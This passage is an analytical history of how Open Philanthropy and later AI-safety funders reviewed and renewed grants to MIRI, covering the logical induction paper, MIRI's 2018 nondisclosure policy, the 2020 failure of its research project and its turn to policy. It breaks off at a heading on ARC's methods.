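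Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real one. The best-known example of such a theory is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming.

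Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the agenda. He doubted that this was mainly because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. If it had been, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews in 2016, but the reviewers had mostly summarised the papers accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's. He did, however, blame poor communication for the fact that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers.

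Because of these two doubts, he gave the agenda about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if it matured while little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought another approach was more promising, in which developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them when it was unsure. If that worked, developers would have little need for MIRI's theory.

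Soares replied that MIRI did not expect each problem it solved to prevent one particular failure. He hoped its theory would help researchers choose appropriate tools and tell whether they were making progress, as probability theory does in machine learning. One commenter argued that the rival approach, which came largely from Christiano, might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise in detail, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties.

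Even with an estimate of 10%, Dewey wanted someone to continue the work, because few other funders would pay for it and because MIRI's researchers had a good record of thinking about AI risk. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its theory applied to advanced AI. He also said that an attempt to use such a theory on the faults of current AI systems would be the thing most likely to raise his estimate. Unlike the 2016 review, this test did not depend on impressing anyone, though MIRI could still object that its theory was meant for systems that did not yet exist.

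### Who was qualified to judge

In 2016, nearly all the people best placed to judge MIRI's agenda had some stake in the answer. All four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different set of research problems, closer to current machine learning. They understood the case for worrying about advanced AI, which most computer science professors had no reason to study. But they had also chosen to work on other problems, so it is unsurprising that they considered other research more promising.

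The published reviews show some of this influence. One adviser, asked for better approaches to the problem in *Asymptotic Convergence*, listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt and acknowledged that the selection was very biased. Another adviser referred to an essay by Christiano when explaining their doubts about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The advisers' opinions about relevance were therefore not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

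One commenter on Dewey's essay made a similar complaint about the funder's choice of advisers and named eight people outside MIRI who knew its work well. But all eight had taken part in the online forum for MIRI's research, one had co-written *Inductive Coherence*, and three joined MIRI soon afterwards. They would have understood the work but not been very independent of MIRI. Another commenter could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it.

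The outside professors were more independent, but most saw one paper each, without the conversations that MIRI considered necessary. One who had looked briefly at two or three other MIRI papers described the researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". The professors' reviews were most useful on correctness and difficulty, where they could point to a faulty lemma or estimate how long an expert would need.

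Because so few people were suited to judge the research, one more reviewer could make a large difference. The following year, a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said this review was a major reason it decided to give MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research.

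## How funders have decided on renewals since 2017

After the 2016 review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI three more general support grants, each larger per year than the one before. Open Philanthropy's public explanations became shorter as the grants grew. Other funders of long-term safety research now publish more about how they choose projects, but their rules for awarding a first grant are much clearer than their rules for renewing one.

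### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the size of the 2016 grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected after its expert review.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, which no outside reviewer had assessed in 2016. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by the field generally and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It did not name the reviewer or quote the review. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more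 AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy said it would not normally give a lab this much because of one good review. The review added to its existing reasons for supporting MIRI, including MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, distinctive views and "value alignment with us". Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research but was now more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is what hits-based funders look for.

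The review did not clearly meet any of the conditions that Open Philanthropy had set in 2016 for its planned two-year reassessment. It came closest to the first, a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, but Open Philanthropy presented the review mainly as an answer to its earlier difficulty in judging MIRI's technical quality. Open Philanthropy also committed to three years of funding before the reassessment was due, so MIRI would keep most of the money whatever the reassessment found.

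### What the reviewer was judging

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published "Logical Induction" in September 2016, the month MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. Their method sets prices for shares in mathematical claims. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so its price can serve as the claim's probability. Each day the algorithm sets new prices, while a separate program works slowly through proofs and outputs the claims it has proved or disproved.

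The traders in this market are also programs. Each one looks at the prices and decides how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its holdings may have many possible values on a given day, because most claims are still unsettled. Write V(n, w) for their value on day n, after subtracting what the trader has paid, if w is the correct way of labelling the claims true or false. Only labellings that fit the proofs announced so far count. The trader exploits the market if, for some fixed b,

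V(n, w) ≥ −b for every n and w, but V(n, w) has no upper limit.

The trader never risks losing more than b dollars, but its possible profit grows without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

This one condition forces the prices to become sensible in several ways. Suppose a claim and its negation both cost 60 cents every day. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, making 20 cents a day without risk. This cannot go on forever with a logical inductor, so the two prices must come to add up to $1.

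The prices must also reflect statistical patterns. Suppose shares in claims of the form "this distant digit of π is 7" keep selling for 20 cents, although only about one in ten pays out. A trader could sell these shares, keeping each bet small relative to its funds, and make about 10 cents a share on average once the digits are computed. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, as long as the digits contain no further pattern that an efficient trader could use. If a fast program lists one provable claim a day, a logical inductor's price for that day's claim approaches $1 as the days pass, even when the proofs would take far longer to find.

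Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm takes a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require orders to change smoothly as prices change. The permitted gains shrink fast enough that their total is finite, which limits the profits of the large trader and therefore of every trader in it.

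"Logical Induction" was a substantial result because it combined what MIRI's two earlier papers on logical uncertainty had handled separately. A logical inductor also forms reasonable beliefs about its own future beliefs, which matters for any theory of systems that reason about themselves.

But the guarantees apply only in the long run. The market would still satisfy the definition if its prices for the first million days were nonsense. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also deals only with beliefs, so a system with ideal mathematical beliefs could still have a dangerous goal. Companies build AI systems by training neural networks, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a trained network would satisfy the condition, or any method for making it do so.

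A very positive review of this work was therefore good evidence that MIRI could produce deep mathematics, which the 2016 reviewers had doubted. It was much weaker evidence that the mathematics would make AI systems safer, although a reviewer interested in safety may have had a view on that too.

### How much one enthusiast should count

The weight of a favourable review also depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a good reviewer has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about research that will prove valuable, and a 10% chance for research that won't. If a donor thinks the research has a 50% chance of being valuable, and the one reviewer they ask is enthusiastic, they should raise that estimate to 75%.

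If the donor asks ten independent reviewers and learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chance that the research is valuable rises to just 60%. At least one of the ten would be enthusiastic 97% of the time if the research were valuable, but also 65% of the time if it were not. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, but it had consulted many experts on MIRI's earlier papers, and it described the new reviewer as the first of this standing to be so excited.

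Giving one enthusiast extra weight is defensible. If most experts lack the background to recognise a valuable idea, the one who recognises it may know something the others don't. The new reviewer was probably also more independent of MIRI than Christiano or Dewey. The defence would be stronger if the reviewer had explained what the sceptics had missed, in a form they could answer.

### The committee that set the 2019 and 2020 grants

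Open Philanthropy used a different process for its next two grants to MIRI. According to *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the funder set up a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers to decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. The members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it and then voted individually on how to divide a set budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes to get the final amounts.

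Averaging votes gives a single enthusiast some influence but not control. If four members of a five-person committee vote to give a group $1 million and the fifth votes for $6 million, the group receives $2 million, an amount nobody chose. But the members do not need to agree on a reason for the grant, so a later grantmaker has no shared argument to check.

In February 2019 the committee's votes led to a two-year grant to MIRI, which reached $2,652,500 after an addition that November. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. It listed planned activities, including alignment research, workshops and a summer fellowship, but cited no new research result, outside review or milestone. By then MIRI had decided to keep much of its new research private, so outsiders had less to judge than in 2017. The committee may have seen some of that research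 among MIRI's materials, but Open Philanthropy did not say so.

The 2020 grant, $7,703,750 over two years, was MIRI's largest until then. Open Philanthropy explained it in almost the same words as before and again referred readers to past write-ups. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, up from the roughly $2.5 million implied by the 2017 grant.

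Part of the increase may therefore reflect MIRI's plans to hire more researchers rather than a higher opinion of its work. A funder that aims to cover a fixed share of a group's budget will pay more whenever the group expands. This helps a growing organisation plan, but the size of the grant then depends partly on the organisation's own ambitions.

Open Philanthropy said it was not providing the level of accountability and vetting it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. It hoped the committee would make its decisions less dependent on one person and give each organisation more people to answer to. MIRI's 2020 announcement also mentions $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half what MIRI had expected. If smaller donors took Open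 Philanthropy's support as evidence of careful vetting, several funders could have been relying on the same limited investigation.

The 2020 grant appears to have been the last of this series, which came to about $14.6 million including the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, soon after the last grant's period ended, and gave its work to two grantmaking teams. The committee set no condition for renewing or ending support in either of its two announcements about MIRI, so neither the growth nor the end of the grants can be read as a judgment of the research.

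### Three newer ways of choosing

Other funders have since developed different procedures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how advisers help Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, distribute his money. The Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and foundations, follows the procedure in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025).

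| Funder | Who judges | Main criteria | Reporting | More money later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 and 2026 | Recommenders, then Tallinn | The value each Recommender sees in giving a project more money | No schedule in the published rules | New application, usually to different people |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 round | Institute researchers, then an independent panel and a board | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team and its resources | Milestone reports and a final report | Possible on request, with no guarantee |
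| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | The funder's grant evaluators | Fit with 21 research areas and the funder's main worries about AI | Not set out in the call | Not set out in the call |

### One enthusiastic Recommender can be enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, in 2025. Each one stated how valuable an applicant's first dollars would be and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew. Tallinn then stated how much he valued following each Recommender's advice, and software combined these figures into suggested grants, which he could adjust. The fund says the system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. The fund recommended $34.33 million in total, well above its estimate of $10–20 million.

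Support for an organisation can be uneven, as it was for MIRI. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the three Recommenders in the "Freedom Track", who looked especially for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. The six in the main track recommended $46,000. The software also created an artificial Recommender by averaging everyone's figures. None of MIRI's total came from this average, perhaps partly because others had already met much of MIRI's need, but it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, another safety organisation.

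Two of the main-track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. Nearly all the money recommended for MIRI came from another track, but the overlap illustrates that people who know this field well often have a stake in it.

Tallinn also made most of MIRI's money, $1,392,000, conditional on outside donations, pledging one dollar for each dollar that MIRI raised by the end of 2025. The fund wanted matching to make organisations less dependent on its own process. Matching brings in other donors' judgement, but they may know less about the research than the Recommenders do. Since MIRI now works mainly on policy, its grant is also weak evidence of what the fund thinks of agent foundations. The fund's more relevant recommendations were $258,000 for John Wentworth's research, $140,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and $593,000 for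 the Eisenstat Research Program, which would receive half of its money through MIRI.

Past grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund must apply again and have no right to a renewal. In its 2026 rules, the fund warned applicants that its Recommenders change with each round and may have different opinions. Changing Recommenders protects against one evaluator's loyalty to an old project, but it also makes it harder to hold a group to its earlier promises, because new Recommenders may not know about them. Recommenders must at least skim each application that has received one of the fund's small early grants, but they don't have to evaluate it fully.

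The 2026 rules also require grantees, by default, to publish their results openly and release software for anyone to use. The fund allows exceptions where openness would make a technology less effective. The requirement gives critics and the next round's Recommenders research they can check, though it does not ensure that anyone will.

### Milestones at the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's selection process is the most like an academic research council's. Its expert advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, according to the UK government. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants sent short proposals in the first round, and the organisers chose 101 for full applications and funded 60.

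Most rejections therefore came at the first stage. The timetable allowed about a week between the deadline for short proposals and the results, and unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. Institute researchers called Research Sponsors judged the proposals at this stage and then helped the shortlisted applicants improve them. The sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to shape. This rule sensibly guards against the attachment that can make a grantmaker reluctant to stop a project.

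The institute had no preference between theory and experiment, but every project had to meet all five criteria, including clear objectives and outputs that could contribute to safer AI. One winning project shows how a theoretical idea can meet them. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They said in advance that they would test at a meaningful scale whether the method helps people steer a model toward safer behaviour.

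After the award, grantees usually have monthly calls with their sponsor. They are paid monthly, after the work is done, as long as they report on agreed milestones. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) says that funders might stop a project that cannot be completed, or ask for part of the money back. At the end, the project team checks the final report to see whether the grantee has met all the agreed outcomes.

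These rules make it hard for a project to stall unnoticed. They are less useful against drift, because a group can deliver every promised paper while the papers become less relevant to real AI systems. They also suit short projects best. Most grants were expected to last six months to two years, and the institute advised only four to six months for projects it paid for directly. Researchers with a ten-year agenda would have to divide it into pieces that look complete much sooner, or find another funder for the rest.

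Grantees of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can ask for more money if they supply reasons, a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, but good results do not guarantee it. They may also have no new round to enter. When the institute announced the first winners, it planned to reopen applications in the summer of 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A well-run project could therefore lose its funding simply because the programme paused.

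### Funding what the evaluators understand

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for proposals. It said that its 21 research areas were biased toward those its evaluators already knew and were not meant as an objective list of the most important work. This bias makes competent assessment more likely but unfamiliar agendas harder to fund.

The funder set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new ways of aligning superintelligent systems. Yet it thought current techniques might well break down on such systems and that better ones would seem to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". It was more welcoming to theory clearly connected to present models. One of its favourite topics was estimating how often a model will do something dangerous when the behaviour is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. A new agenda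 like the one MIRI began with would probably have faced the high bar.

The funder's call for proposals covered projects of six months to two years and general support for existing organisations, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. For a small grant, some further information and a short video call would usually be enough. Applicants for larger grants could expect to discuss the funder's biggest doubts, and the funder hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. These steps end with the decision to make a grant, so applicants could not learn from them what would earn a second one.

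### Results, trust and the choice of reviewers

A research result clearly influenced Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal of MIRI's funding, but only after one respected person had vouched for it. Before the review, Open Philanthropy did not think it could reliably judge the technical quality of MIRI's work. If it had happened to ask someone else, the same result might have earned MIRI much less.

The funder also counted the values of MIRI's people and their long concern with AI risk in MIRI's favour. Such trust can be a good reason to start funding a group whose field has few qualified judges. It is a weaker reason to renew, because people can keep their good intentions and sound judgement while their agenda drifts, and because by then there should be some work to examine. The public case for the 2019 and 2020 grants rested on earlier assessments and the committee's private judgement, so an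 outsider cannot tell whether MIRI's newer research helped the case for renewal, hurt it or made no difference.

The Alignment Project ties renewal most explicitly to results, but mainly to whether grantees deliver what they promised. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, renewal depends more on who the Recommenders are that year. Neither method requires the next evaluator to ask whether the reasons for the first grant still hold. Open Philanthropy could easily have done this for MIRI, since it had already published its conditions in 2016. A page comparing those conditions with MIRI's later work would have shown which ones MIRI had met and which ones Open Philanthropy had decided no longer mattered.

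## Unpublished research at MIRI and the end of its programme

While Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were growing, MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them. Two years later its leaders said their main project had largely failed, and in 2024 MIRI also parted with its agent foundations team.

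### The project that began in 2017

Until 2017 most of MIRI's research was mathematics. That year it added a second line of work that involved building software. In December MIRI (2017) told donors it hoped to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and warned that most of what they tried would not work.

Nate Soares (2018) gave a fuller account the following November in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Companies build most AI systems by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score. Soares thought that a very capable system built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation that people could understand from the start. It also hoped to learn how to make parts of thinking transparent, and to run computer experiments on deeper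 alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. The ideas came from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the project about three years earlier.

Soares gave no technical details, but he said that the new methods would not compete with machine learning on speed or convenience, and that most people outside MIRI would probably find them of no practical interest.

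He called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, when he was ten he could not understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer. By the age of 20 he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he was no longer confused. He thought that researchers were still confused in this way about what it means for an AI system to "optimise" for something, or for people to aim it at a goal. He valued logical induction for the same reason. He did not expect anyone to use the algorithm, but it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier.

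This is a reasonable aim for a young subject but hard to test. Other mathematicians could check the new ideas about infinity by using them. But Soares admitted that, for now, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He said MIRI had its own views on which short-term achievements would show progress, but he did not list them.

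### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares's most distinctive argument for secrecy was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two earlier ideas. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores an upper and a lower limit for each number, so that users know how large the error might be. This makes calculations safer but does not speed up other methods. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out. If powerful AI was very close, new theory would hardly affect when it arrived. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was close.

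Researchers had also noticed that they avoided thinking about ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to release it.

His other reasons were about time. MIRI thought it was working to a deadline, and that its staff could make faster progress if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares compared their notes to those of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. He thought most scientists could wait for the equations. People who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the motivation anyway, and Soares knew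 of no venue in AI where a researcher could report simply being less confused. MIRI could also decide later which results to share, and with whom.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them by working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have sped up their own work.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and other scientists.
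- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and put a strain on relationships.

He planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing others down, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to be felt in full. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because it was less short of money than before.

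MIRI's reasons for not publishing support different amounts of secrecy. If writing papers takes too long, researchers can stop writing them and still let a visitor examine the work for a week. Even if they fear helping others build dangerous AI, they can show the work to a reviewer who will keep it secret. MIRI had found two such reviewers in 2016, when it showed logical induction to Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey before publishing it. Researchers who don't have to justify an intuition save time if it is right, but they also lose a chance to discover that it is wrong.

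### What supporters and critics said

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) is a post linking to the announcement from LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Ben Pace thought the policy would be very bad for building the field but made sense for a group concerned only with research. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited his originality to three years of working alone. David Manheim recognised the problem of self-censorship from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing threats publicly in case it gives someone ideas.

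Donald Hobson pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning the subject from its published work, and asked it to post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe to publish. TurnTrout, a commenter planning a doctoral dissertation on related problems, expected to duplicate results MIRI already had.

Two commenters addressed the substance of the project. John Maxwell supported its aim but thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because a program that recognises cats has to be complicated however people build it. His objection was sensible, but he had only a few sentences of description to go on and could not know whether MIRI had an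 answer.

A donor who published a yearly comparison of AI safety groups had supported MIRI for many years but stopped after the announcement. He accepted that some research might need to stay secret, and that donors who demanded results might push researchers to reveal something dangerous. But he could not tell a group with important secrets from one that had produced nothing publishable or liked to believe it had secrets. He suggested that large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to others, but MIRI had not disclosed any such arrangement.

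One of MIRI's supporters replied a year later that little had been lost, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics had ignored it, and the few outsiders who engaged had mainly said they did not see why it would succeed. That is a fair description of much of MIRI's history, but the published work on logical induction had done something a private result could not, which was to win over the reviewer who helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase MIRI's funding.

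### What donors could still observe

MIRI (2019) reported that by December 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth was about to start, which would bring the research team to 20. Its spending rose from about $2 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018 and around $6 million in 2019. In 2017 it had expected to spend only $3.5 million in 2019. Donors could tell from these figures that MIRI was able to recruit people and raise money, but not whether the new staff were making progress in their research.

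Donors could also read some of the research, because MIRI continued its agent foundations work alongside the new project and published part of it. In "Embedded Agency", Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski presented most of the agenda as a single problem. Standard theories describe an agent outside its world, like a player looking at a chessboard, whereas a real agent is part of the world, is smaller than it, and has to reason about itself.

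Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 on each part of this work. He later scored the published results on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest progress and 3 modest progress.

| Area | Question | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when its world contains other agents that can predict it? | 3 | 2 |
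| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world that is larger than itself and includes it? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent build a helper or successor that it can trust? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent keep its own parts from working against one another? | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Work that covers several of these areas | 2 | 2 |

Few research groups publish such candid scores, but MIRI warned that they did not represent its overall progress, because more of the year's work had turned out to be private than Garrabrant expected. A low score could therefore mean that the research had gone badly or that the best of it was secret. MIRI then stopped making such predictions, which had been one of the few public tests it set for itself, because it could not tell what it would disclose in 2019.

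Promised papers were another possible check on MIRI's work. In late 2018 MIRI described its recent public results as relatively small compared with two papers still to come. "Risks from Learned Optimization", on how a trained system might develop goals of its own, appeared in 2019, and MIRI was very pleased with the discussion it started. The other paper was to describe Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the problem of how a system can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Soares had said the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but MIRI's reviews of its work in 2019 and 2020 do not list it.

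Donors had to rely on the leaders' reports about the private project. MIRI described progress in 2018 as "steady and significant", though significantly slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 Soares said progress had been slower than expected but he felt less confused every week. He mentioned the discovery that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results by then, but expected some "reasonably soon".

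A researcher on a sound project might well have felt this way, but so might one slowly tidying up a theory that would never work. The reports would have been more informative if Soares had said which results he expected and by when.

Individual donors gave less to MIRI's annual fundraisers, which raised $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the target was $1 million, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). Several donors had said they disagreed with the secrecy or lacked the information to assess MIRI. But MIRI also suggested seven other possible causes, including the price of cryptocurrency, and did not know how much each had mattered. Large grants kept its income high, so the fall in donations put little pressure on the research.

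### The verdict of December 2020

In 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought progress was too slow, given how soon they expected powerful AI and how hard they thought alignment would be.

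The verdict came nearly four years after the project began and 25 months after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. From 2018 to 2020, MIRI spent about $17 million on the project and all its other work, including agent foundations and workshops. Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it and others moved to different experiments.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. A better team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI had only made mistakes in carrying them out, but nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was wrong. MIRI's announcement contained no technical account that would help an outsider decide between these explanations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said only that there had been "less concrete progress than we expected".

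The statement did not apply to agent foundations. MIRI named two pieces of public work from that year as its most interesting. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its world depends on how an observer divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners who may not have considered the true explanation. Journals had also accepted two papers by MIRI researchers since 2019, so part of the older agenda was still passing peer review while the newer one had no outside readers.

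### The turn to policy and the end of the agent foundations team

MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan in 2021 and 2022 without finding one. They were pessimistic about almost everyone else's research too. *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in 2022 and described as a poorly organised list of rants, set out his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. After ChatGPT's release, MIRI's leaders found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they had expected. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities in 2023 and explained the change in a public announcement in January 2024. It thought an international agreement to halt the development of AI smarter than humans was very unlikely to come in time, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI still had more to contribute through research.

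MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a new team to study the technical side of AI regulation. The team had two members and planned to grow to between five and eight by the end of the year. In June MIRI (2024) said that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally backed the team, no longer expected its kind of research to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

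In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's announcement, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would not support the research that a halt was supposed to make time for. A member of MIRI's staff answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

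The researchers had no new organisation ready to take them on when MIRI ended their programme. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. The process that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A new network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of the former staff but received relatively little, and the researchers continued to apply for funding separately.

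The field survived, and Kosoy's group and the Eisenstat Research Program both found funders. Sam Eisenstat had produced several of the results that MIRI published in 2018, and half of his program's 2025 grant was to pass through MIRI, so MIRI had not fully separated from this kind of research.

At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves and decided not to hold a fundraiser. A member of MIRI's communications team said on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. As of 2026, MIRI still describes alignment research as a small part of its work.

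### Honest insiders and uninformed outsiders

MIRI's leaders deserve credit for how they ended the 2017 project. It was built on their own ideas, no funder had told them to stop, and they called it a failure when they could have been vaguer. They also chose not to run a fundraiser that winter because they wanted firmer plans before asking for money. Research on escalating commitment would predict the opposite. Candour was less risky than usual because a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy had begun that spring, but many organisations in that position would have said nothing.

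But donors who relied on MIRI's leaders also needed them to judge their own progress well, and their record on that is worse. In 2018 they did not expect the research to end soon, and in 2019 they expected exciting results before long. Their decision to stop is also weaker evidence against the research than it seems, because people who expect nearly every approach to alignment to fail may give up a good project as readily as a bad one.

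Outsiders could have questioned the project's relevance from the start. Soares had said publicly that MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent and was not trying to match its speed or convenience, so they could have asked why companies would adopt such a method in time. Companies have not moved away from deep learning since. Progress was much harder to judge. By the end of 2019, an attentive donor could have noticed two reports of slow progress and that a promised paper had not appeared, which might have justified some hard questions but not much more.

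Outsiders still can't check the reasons for either decision. The argument against agent foundations depends on the leaders' private estimates of how soon dangerous AI will arrive and how long the mathematics would take. Someone who accepts the first estimate may reasonably dispute the second.

MIRI could have given donors a better way to judge its progress without revealing its research. Scientists once used sealed envelopes to prove later what they had known and when. Similarly, at the end of 2018 MIRI could have given a trusted outsider a sealed list of the results it expected within a year. When Soares reported in December 2019 that progress was slower than expected, the outsider could have opened the list and told donors how much of it MIRI had achieved.

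## How ARC tests its own ideas: counterexamples and numerical targets

ARC's researchers also work on theory that rarely appears in journals, but unlike MIRI after 2018, they have published most of their reasoning and how they try to prove themselves wrong. At first they tested proposals by imagining situations in which the proposals would fail. Since 2025 they have also had the numerical target of predicting a neural network's average behaviour at least as well as running it many times does.

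### The guarded diamond

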